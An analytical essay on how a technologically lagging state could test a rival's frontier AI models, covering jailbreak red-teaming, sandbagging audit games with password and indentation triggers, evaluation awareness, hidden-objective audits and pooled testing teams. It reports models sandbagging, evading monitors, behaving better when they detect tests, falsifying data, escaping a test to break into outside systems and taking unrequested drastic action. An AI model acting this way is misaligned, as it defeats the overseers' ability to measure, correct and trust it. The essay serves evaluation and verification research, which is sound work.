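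The first serious evidence the other way comes from tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the model with grey-box access and, according to OpenAI, found no jailbreak that met the company's criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model capable of providing it. Two months earlier, private testers of GPT-5.6 had found problems that OpenAI needed to fix before launch.

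OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added safeguards against them. Its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies during these searches. The outside teams may have missed these jailbreaks because they could see less, the jailbreaks may have been too weak to meet the criteria, or OpenAI may have blocked them before the outside teams tried. A government interpreting the outside teams' null result would want to know which explanation is correct.

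Astra's resistance to jailbreaks came from training as well as general ability. It refuses 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. An equally capable model without that training might still be easy to jailbreak.

The forecast also assumes that human attackers won't improve, but they do adopt better tools. AISI did so with its automated technique and CAISI with ChatGPT Agent, and a lagging state's experts can do the same with a downloaded model. It is not yet clear whether this will let them keep up with defences like Astra's.

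## Finding abilities and aims that a stronger model does not show

A lag in AI should hurt a testing team most when it tries to find out what a model can do at its best, or what it would do if nobody were checking. A tester who jailbreaks a model can see that the jailbreak worked. These questions are harder to answer because the tests give a result either way, and the testers can't easily tell whether it is right. A low score on a hacking test could mean that the model is bad at hacking, that the testers gave it poor tools, or that it failed on purpose. A model that behaves well in a staged scenario may be doing so only because it noticed the staging.

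### Getting a model to do its best

Suppose inspectors want to know whether a model can break into a certain kind of server. They first give it clear instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. Then they give it tools, such as a command line and a debugger, inside a program that runs each command on a test machine and returns the output, so the model can see what went wrong and try again. Next they allow more computing time for longer reasoning or more attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 14% chance of at least one success in three tries and a 92% chance in 50. Finally, testers with enough access can fine-tune the model, or train it further on a few examples, to remove its refusals or show it what a good answer looks like.

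Each step can reveal ability that the earlier ones missed, and testers can't be certain they have found all of it. They also have to decide when to stop each test. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, it used a standard agent program and allowed a million weighted tokens (a measure of how much text the model reads and writes) on two of its tests and half that on a third. A team that had tested only weaker models might set the limit at the point where those models stop improving, and cut off a stronger model that was still making progress.

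A lagging state could check its setup as CAISI did, by reproducing a score the developer has published. But a host that wanted to hide an ability would not publish a score for it.

Refusals also lower scores. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI as counting every refusal as a success and treating the result as a conservative upper limit on the model's ability. Any tester can do this, however far behind it is in AI. But it works only if the model refuses openly, because a model that gives a plausible wrong answer instead will still get a low score.

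### When the model fails on purpose

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, reports in its summary *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged, deliberately underperforming to stop evaluators from removing its capabilities. A model can also sandbag because it was told to. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can do this in ways that get past monitors designed to catch it. A host that wanted inspectors to see a low score could give its model the same instruction, or train it to underperform.

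In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom work at Britain's AISI, tested whether auditors can catch a model trained to underperform deliberately. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. Cedar, built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, imitated a much smaller Llama model on a wide range of tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Oak, built from the same model, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the prompt described its tools with the usual four-space indentation rather than two spaces.

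The other three models were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors, or blue team, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, and then 80 more with training allowed.

They correctly classified one of the five models in the first round and two in the second. After the first round, they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

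| Method | Access it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's answers | Black-box | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised false alarms about honest models |
| Trying different prompts | Black-box | Raised some scores, but those of honest models as well |
| Coaxing the model to incriminate itself | Black-box | No useful confessions |
| Deception probes, which look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity | Weights | Pointed to Cedar, but misfired on the double negatives |
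| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Weights or a training service | Restored both sandbaggers' full performance, and sometimes raised honest models' scores |
| Training on a different task | Weights or a training service | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Weights or a training service | No gain |
| Probes trained on examples of sandbagging (after the game) | Weights | About as useful as the deception probes |
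| Adding random noise to the weights (after the game) | Weights | Small and unreliable gains |
| Sparse autoencoders, which split internal activity into readable features (after the game) | Weights | Some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have settled the matter |

Oak's results on the hacking challenges show how much the elicitation method can matter. Prompting raised its score by 8 percentage points. The blue team ran out of time to try training it on a single solved challenge, but when the researchers did so afterwards, its score rose by 35 points. Using the right indentation raised it by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than undo the sandbagging. Even highly skilled inspectors would have missed most of the 35-point gain if they could only send prompts.

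The training also relied on solved examples from Claude Opus, which is far more capable than the Llama models under test. A lagging state's inspectors would have no such model. They could ask a human expert to write the examples, which is the situation Taylor and colleagues wanted to imitate. That should work for many hacking challenges and laboratory protocols, but not for a task that nobody on the team can do. If the inspectors could at least recognise success at such a task, they could let the model try repeatedly and reward the attempts that worked. But if the model deliberately failed every time, there would be no successful attempts to reward.

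They would also need an example for each ability they cared about. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. Training Cedar on one science question did raise its hacking score by 17 points, because Cedar sandbagged in the same way nearly everywhere, but a host that wanted to hide a single ability would do better to make its model sandbag as Oak did.

The blue team made its worst mistake on a model called Yew. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model that the team already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing so that it would look bigger. The team expected a bigger model to do better, found Yew's failures suspicious, and ended up 95% sure that it was sandbagging. A lagging state could easily make the same mistake with a foreign frontier model, because it has no comparable model of its own to use as a baseline for normal scores.

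Inspectors may not need to prove that a model is sandbagging, though. If an agreement limits what models can do, inspectors only need to bring out the hidden ability, and the training did that for both sandbaggers. The game also resembles an inspection in that the red team tried to fool the auditors. But one game with two sandbaggers is too little evidence to estimate how reliably any team can detect sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging may be harder to train out of it.

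### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, causes a similar problem for testers who want to know how a model behaves. They usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, treat the first measure as a lower bound, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. They think the second is closer to an upper bound, because the question prompts the model to look for clues.

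Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, a widely quoted figure that OpenAI reports in Astra's system card. The rate was 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and 50.6% for Astra at its highest setting. Apollo left out Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to that model's reasoning.

Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's aims, because Astra so often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had so little time. Apollo is an experienced tester, so the evidence would have been weak even for a state that did not lag.

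The figures for DeepSeek come from a report that the Chinese safety company Fangcun Yueqian (方寸跃迁) published on October 26, 2026. The technology outlet 新智元 summarises it in *瞒不住了！Claude逃出沙箱，GPT-6装乖被抓，顶尖学者纷纷警告* (2026). The figures cover only one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, which showed evaluation awareness in 77–95% of cases when a test contained an obvious safety conflict, and in 25–67% when the tasks looked like ordinary engineering or research. The model was usually much less suspicious of private tests that the company wrote itself than of well-known public ones, which may have leaked into the training data. Writing new tests requires time and care but not a frontier model.

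Evaluation awareness is also spreading quickly. Neo Research, a small laboratory in Singapore, gave Chinese models a public test in which a fictional company threatens the model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that awareness among these models rose from near zero to close to American levels within months. Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*), and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17% (notice for an event on the findings, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*). Chinese testers can therefore now practise on domestic models that suspect they are being tested.

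Models identify tests much more often when researchers ask them directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of conventional tests and only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

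There is some evidence that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models that reasoned openly about being in a test took fewer covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase those actions. If so, a test that the model recognises would make it look better behaved than it is.

A test could also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. AISI simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew the targets weren't real, the test exaggerates the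 danger. AISI has not settled whether this happened, and notes that other companies' models took real out-of-bounds actions after wrongly calling parts of their surroundings simulated.

Reading the model's reasoning helps testers with such questions, and a host could grant this access fairly easily, but it may not stay useful for long. When OpenAI told models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra did so in 60.9% of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. A model that can control its reasoning this well could leave out its suspicions.

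### Building a scenario that a stronger model takes for real

Ahlqvist and colleagues measured how convincing a tester's scenarios are. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays everyone and everything in it, while the target model responds. They then showed a fresh copy of the target one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit transcript half the time.

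They also tried to improve the scenarios by having a copy of the target criticise each of the auditor's planned moves, which the auditor then revised. The two auditors differed in how much they revised and by what method, so figures in the last column of the table can be compared only for the same auditor.

| Auditor | Target | Ordinary audits that beat real transcripts | With a copy of the target as critic |
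|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

A weaker auditor can't reliably fool a stronger target, at least when the target looks for signs of a test, but neither can an equal one. Opus 4.7 beat real transcripts only 3% of the time against itself. The target's capability mattered more than the auditor's, since the stronger auditor did hardly better than the weaker one against Sonnet 4.6 (12%, compared with 10%). A lagging state would therefore do badly at fooling a strong target, but so would the leading state's own testers, which makes the lag itself less important.

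The critic helped in every case. The version used with Sonnet 4.6 as auditor needed only to send prompts to the target, while the one used with Opus 4.7 also needed the probabilities that the target assigned to its possible answers. The two versions worked about equally well when Ahlqvist and colleagues tried them against Sonnet 4.6 with the same auditor. Such a critic gives a weak tester another way to use the ability of the model it is testing. The risk is that a model that is concealing something could give bad advice. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't test for it. GPT-5.5's advice tended to steer audits away from the behaviour they were supposed to test, apparently because the model lost track of the goal.

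More realistic audits also changed what the testers found. Sonnet 4.6 refused when cruder audits made the harm obvious, but it was more likely to go along when the auditor hid the harm in routine work. GPT-5.5 showed less worrying behaviour in the realistic audits. Much of its worrying behaviour in ordinary audits had been drastic action that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits rarely provoked such action.

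Testers can't safely assume they have fooled a model just because it voices no suspicion. Using the critic reduced the share of audits in which Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion from 19% to under 1%, but when asked to compare transcripts, the model still picked out the real one 89% of the time.

Running the target inside the software its customers use also makes a test more realistic. For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues put each model inside its own company's coding program, such as Claude Code, and fed it invented results. This raised the audits' success rate from 9% to 21% against Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% against GPT-5.5. Adding the critic raised the rate against GPT-5.5 to 9%. The gains against the other targets were too small to be sure of.

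### Replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid most of the staging if they have records of real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release compared these rates with those in real use. GPT-5.2 showed about as little awareness of being tested in the replayed conversations as in real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on all three measures.

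This takes only data and a model good enough to grade the replies, so the tester doesn't need to be clever. OpenAI has the best data, but outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data were typically off by a factor of 1.75, and those from WildChat by 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Graders that couldn't read the model's reasoning did slightly worse on deceptive behaviour, though the difference could be due to chance. A lagging state could do this today with any model it can send prompts to.

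Agents that run commands are harder to replay, because somebody has to supply the results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 invent the results, and had another copy of GPT-5.4 pick which of two sessions was real. With no extra information, the invented session passed for the real one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code the user had been working on, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The rate rose to 49.5%, which is about the best possible, since a judge that couldn't tell the sessions apart would be wrong half the time. The same model did the simulating both times, so the improvement came entirely from the added information.

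This is the clearest case of access making up for weaker capability, but rivals would be very reluctant to give that kind of access. The sessions came from OpenAI's own employees and contained its internal code. It's hard to imagine OpenAI showing them to a Chinese team, or DeepSeek showing its own to Americans.

The replay is imperfect even with such access. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The comparison is loose because several different models produced the originals. A replay of one million conversations would also probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. A hidden aim that only a particular trigger brings out won't appear unless the records happen to contain that trigger.

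### Looking for a hidden aim

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams of auditors found the objective. The team that failed had neither the model's weights nor its training data.

This suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are very few. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with less access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear how much each helped. That matters because a rival would probably be more willing to show inspectors the weights on a guarded machine than to hand over its training data.

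Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The auditor, an AI agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each target 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

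With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three further black-box techniques, including prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue, made no difference when the agent had to use them by itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of these techniques, the agent never tried it. When Sheshadri and colleagues had another model write many varied prompts for each technique, success rose to between 52% and 58%. The access and the investigating model were the same, so the gain came from better engineering and some help from a second model.

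Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse than this. They raised success from 40% to 47% on one of the easier groups of targets, but did slightly worse than plain chat on the models with the strongest training against confession. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool added more than about two points to chat's success rate. A state that planted an aim in its own model would presumably train the model to make that aim at least this hard to find.

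So weights are not always as useful as the 2025 result suggests, at least to an auditor that doesn't know how to use them. Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to draw the conclusion. One target cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The internal tools showed features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Human auditors, or a better model, might have made the connection.

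Even the black-box techniques need more than a customer's access. Prefilling works only if the developer lets outsiders write part of the model's answer. In experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, prefilling was available for Haiku 4.5 but apparently not for the larger Claude models. The host would have to enable it for the inspectors, which would reveal much less than sharing the weights.

Testing also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can give some machine-learning models backdoors that no practical test will find, in certain cases even if the tester has the weights.

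Neither the sandbagging game nor *AuditBench* put its auditors in a lagging state's position. Both sandbaggers in the game and all 56 targets in *AuditBench* were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. Haiku 4.5 is small but newer and more capable than Llama 3.3 70B, and the human auditors in the sandbagging game had Claude Opus to help them. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment with auditors whose best model is clearly weaker than the target. Any state could run it itself by planting aims in the newest open-weight model and giving its testers only models that are six months or a year older.

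## Shared tools, borrowed models and pooled teams

Many of the auditors in those experiments had outside help. Claude Opus wrote solved examples for one team, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran their audits on a public tool, and copies of the target models criticised the auditors' plans. A lagging state might get similar help from public software, the leading state's own models or other countries' experts. The argument's fifth premise is that none of this help would make up for the lag and also be acceptable to both rivals.

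### Public testing tools

In 2024 AISI released Inspect, a testing framework that CAISI also uses. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then sends the tasks to any model the tester can reach, runs the model's commands on an isolated machine and logs what happened. A state that adopts it saves months of engineering, and other countries can read its logs. But someone still has to devise the tasks, including any attacks.

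Petri, the tool that Ahlqvist and colleagues used, automates some of that thinking. The tester describes a situation in a sentence or two, the auditor model works out the rest, and a judge model scores the transcript for deception and other misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder for a model to recognise. Anthropic later released an add-on called Dish, which runs the target with its real system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the software that normally surrounds it. Foreign inspectors would have to get both from the host. Petri is also limited by the quality of its auditor model, and a lagging state would probably have to use a downloaded one.

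Anthropic has handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also helps AISI develop Inspect. Officials in Beijing might not see an American company, a nonprofit it chose and a British government institute as neutral. But both tools' code is public, so Chinese engineers can read it, change it and run their own copies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) suggests that rivals develop verification tools in the open and pay people who find bugs, so that someone would probably discover a backdoor.

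Public code isn't always safe, though. In 2024 a volunteer slipped a backdoor into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after spending about two years gaining its maintainer's trust. A Microsoft engineer found the backdoor only because logins were taking half a second too long.

A blind spot would be harder to find than a backdoor, because a tool that doesn't test for a certain kind of flaw contains no suspicious code. A state could check the tool by planting flaws in open-weight models and seeing which flaws it misses, but this would only cover the kinds of flaws the state has thought of.

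### When the host has seen the test

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) argues for public, standardised tests. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing work in 2023 and thinks models are improving much faster than anyone's ability to check them. Under this proposal, CAISI would publish some of its tests and keep others classified, and federal agencies would ask for results on the public ones before buying a model. Taylor also wants testers to work inside the companies during development, much as chip-makers measure a wafer at every step because a test at the end shows only that the wafer failed.

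The proposal is for American testers, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese team embedded at OpenAI. But a lagging state could run the same public tests as CAISI and compare the scores.

Publishing a test also shows the side being tested how to pass it. Jake Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question decades ago. The algorithms that protect US government data are public, and people trust them partly because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, chose the newest ones through a public process.

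This comparison only partly works. A cipher can be published safely because its users keep a key secret, but a list of 500 dangerous requests has no equivalent protection. Once it is published, a developer can train its model to refuse those requests without making it refuse other dangerous ones. NIST's record would also worry a rival. In 2006 it approved a random-number generator that cryptographers warned a year later might contain a backdoor. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency had planted one. Publication let outsiders spot the problem, but NIST did not withdraw the standard until 2014.

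Inspectors learn less from a published test, even if the developer is honest. Suppose a test catches 60% of flaws of a certain kind, and the developer runs it before release and fixes everything it finds. Any remaining flaws are ones the test misses, so foreign inspectors who run it again will find nothing. Their result still has some value, because it confirms that the developer fixed what the test found. If they had put the chance of a flaw at 50%, they can now lower it to 29%. But a developer that had trained its model to recognise the test and behave well, without fixing anything, would get the same clean result, and the chance would still be 50%. The inspectors can't tell from the score alone which of these happened.

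Petri may already have this problem. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Even if a company never trains its models on Petri, adjusting them repeatedly until they do well on it may make them behave better on Petri than elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues call this benchmark-chasing and say it can do good when the benchmark measures safety.

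A state that uses public testing software can regain some secrecy by keeping its test scenarios private. Petri generates a new conversation on each run and accepts any scenario, so a Chinese team could write a few hundred scenarios in secret and use each only once. In Fangcun Yueqian's tests, DeepSeek's model was usually less suspicious of the company's own private tests than of well-known ones. But each scenario would stay secret only until its first run on the host's servers, where the host could record every message.

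Cryptography could more directly help inspectors know what the host actually tested. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove to the other that it used the right code and the right data. An American company could use such a proof to show that it had run the inspectors' test on the model it sells, without revealing the weights. For very large models, these proofs still take far more computing than the test itself, and they can't make a weak test stronger.

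Jake Taylor gives one example where the checker needs hardly any skill. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and its solutions included proofs that anyone can download and have a computer check in minutes. A country with no AI industry could verify them. But nobody can write a proof like that for the claim that a model will never help someone make a nerve agent. Bucknall and colleagues describe the existing methods as severely underdeveloped and inadequate for language models.

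### Attacking with the leader's own model

A lagging state whose attacking models are too weak could borrow the leader's. Under Panfilov and colleagues' formula, closing a one-unit capability gap multiplies an attack's odds of success by about 5.6. CAISI has already used ChatGPT Agent to find vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent.

A model that refuses to help hackers often refuses to help testers too, because both groups ask for the same things. A state can remove these refusals from a model it has downloaded, but not from one it reaches over the internet.

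In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability when they got out of the test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. According to Jake Taylor, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing. Wei (2026) writes in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that several leading closed models reportedly gave the defenders little help because their safety rules couldn't distinguish the attacker from the victim. Hugging Face instead analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

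Wei is a former correspondent of China's state broadcaster, and the article is an opinion column that criticises Washington's treatment of Chinese models. Still, the account is plausible, because a request to explain malicious code looks much the same whoever sends it. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, but it was apparently more useful to the defenders than a better model that refused. They were investigating an attack, not red-teaming a model, but testers would have to make a similar choice.

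Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict access to their models in China. A host could lift these restrictions and the refusals for an inspection, but it would be lending a rival an excellent hacking tool. It could limit the risk by keeping the model on its own machines and letting the visitors use it only against the target. The host would then see every attack they tried.

The visitors would have to worry about tampering, because the host controls the attacking model and has an interest in seeing the attacks fail. It could secretly instruct the model to underperform, or serve a weaker version under the same name. The visitors could first test the model on open-weight targets with planted flaws, where they know what it should find. But if it did well there and badly against the American target, they would not know whether the target was secure or the host had instructed the model to underperform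 against it.

A borrowed attack model may have been rigged to miss flaws, but it can't fake them, because others can replay every successful attack. It therefore makes sense for the state to use the model alongside its own attackers, accept whatever it finds and give its failures no weight. Used this way, the model can help the team find more flaws, and it wastes only time if it is rigged. If the team finds nothing, the state still can't assume that the borrowed model made the search more thorough.

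A borrowed model is riskier as a judge. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that tended to make the same mistakes as they did, even after accounting for the models' real accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). An American judge model might likewise be too lenient on an American target, even if nobody had tampered with the judge. The size of the effect could be quite different in red-teaming, where the judge assesses harm rather than exam answers.

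### Pooling weak teams

If three teams, each with a detection power of 0.3, test the same model and their misses are independent, all three miss a flaw with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34, so their combined power is about 0.66. If they share the same blind spots, their combined power is still 0.3.

Most pools would fall somewhere in between. Suppose every team misses the same half of all flaws, because nobody has thought of the right kind of attack, and each team has a 60% chance of finding any other flaw. Each team's power is still 0.3, but their combined power can never exceed 0.5.

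| How the teams' misses overlap | Power of three teams | Chance of a flaw if all three find nothing | Power of ten teams | Chance of a flaw if all ten find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.66 | 26% | 0.97 | 3% |
| Half of all flaws invisible to everyone | 0.47 | 35% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Identical | 0.30 | 41% | 0.30 | 41% |

The percentages assume a 50% chance, before testing, that the model has a flaw. If teams miss flaws independently, ten weak teams do better than one team with a power of 0.9. If no team can detect half of the flaws, going from three teams to ten adds almost nothing.

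How many flaws a pool of teams can find therefore depends on how many every team misses. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, makes the same point about models that answer questions. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can be right more often than 1 − β. Chen also proves that comparing models two at a time can't determine β.

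Suppose a Chinese, an Indian and a Brazilian red team test a model with four equally common kinds of flaw. All three teams miss kind A, while only the Chinese team misses kind B, only the Indian team misses kind C and only the Brazilian team misses kind D. Each team then misses half of the flaws, and any two teams both miss a quarter, as they would if their misses were independent. If the misses of all three were independent, an eighth of the flaws would escape everyone. A quarter do, because all three teams miss kind A, so a government that checked only pairs of teams would overestimate how many flaws the pool catches.

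Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including the leading American and Chinese ones. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. When the models had to write out answers to graduate-level science questions instead of choosing from a list, none of them answered correctly on 12.7% of the questions.

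Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one, mainly because it was hard to predict which model would be right on a given question. A red team doesn't have that difficulty, because it can replay a successful attack and needs only one. However, a pooled red team still can't find a flaw that none of its members can find.

### Do differently built models make different mistakes?

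Work by Goel and colleagues suggests that using models from different countries to get independent attackers helps less as models improve. Their measure of similarity accounts for the fact that two accurate models will often agree by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, they have gone half of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

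Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern. In that study, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

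Both results come from models that are now old. Goel and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and they don't know why the errors converge. Among Chen's newer models, errors correlated only slightly more between models from the same developer (0.53) than between models from different ones (0.46). On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. If American accusations of distillation are right, some Chinese models will also have learned American models' mistakes directly.

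Pooling people looks more promising. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from American, Chinese and European companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With φ at 0.39, nine models were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. But the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people share didn't count as a mistake.

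Forecasts of real events avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models are American, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

None of these studies measured red-teaming, but the jailbreak experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues allows a rough check of whether attackers share blind spots. DeepSeek-R1 on its own obtained jailbreaks on 63 of the 70 requests, and at least one of the four attacking models succeeded on 68. If the models' misses had been independent, all four would have been expected to fail on about 0.2 requests instead of two. That fits with shared blind spots, but two requests are very little evidence.

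Ten teams that all use the same downloaded model may be worth little more than one. A hacker, a virologist and a physicist trained in different countries probably have less in common than those teams do, at least if they don't agree on their methods beforehand. A weaker member can also be useful if it is different enough from the others. When Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' answers, the strong models gained most where the two had made different mistakes.

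Pooling teams creates its own political difficulties. The host has to admit people from several governments, any of whom might leak what they learn. A member that finds a jailbreak also has a reason to hide it, because a working jailbreak for the best American model is valuable to its intelligence service. The other members couldn't tell whether it had hidden a jailbreak or failed to find one.

### Joint tests by friendly institutes

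The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the closest thing to a pooled team so far. Its ten founding members in November 2024, which did not include China, were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

American, British and Singaporean testers led a pilot that month on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. They used Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Although they ran the same tests on the same model, they found that small differences in how they hosted the model and set up the tests could change the results.

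The next exercise, in early 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Some literal translations missed the cultural context that made a request harmful. The judge models' ratings differed from the human reviewers' on some answers, more often in some languages than in others, and the reviewers needed clearer instructions.

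A third exercise, in mid-2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot, did not take part.

These institutes trusted one another and tested openly available models in the first two exercises, yet they needed several rounds to make their results comparable. Rivals would face the same problems and would also wonder whether a discrepancy was deliberate. If Chinese and American teams got different scores for the same model, each could accuse the other of rigging the test when the real cause was a hosting setting.

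The exercises did have one advantage, as local testers supplied languages and cultural knowledge that the developers probably lacked. A lagging state should want this advantage because such expertise doesn't depend on having good AI and can expose real flaws that appear only in a language like Telugu.

### Instruments that neither side trusted

Inspectors might use their own equipment to spy, but hosts might rig any equipment they supply. Daley notes that on-site inspections in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage. Arms-control experts have since found several ways to handle this problem.

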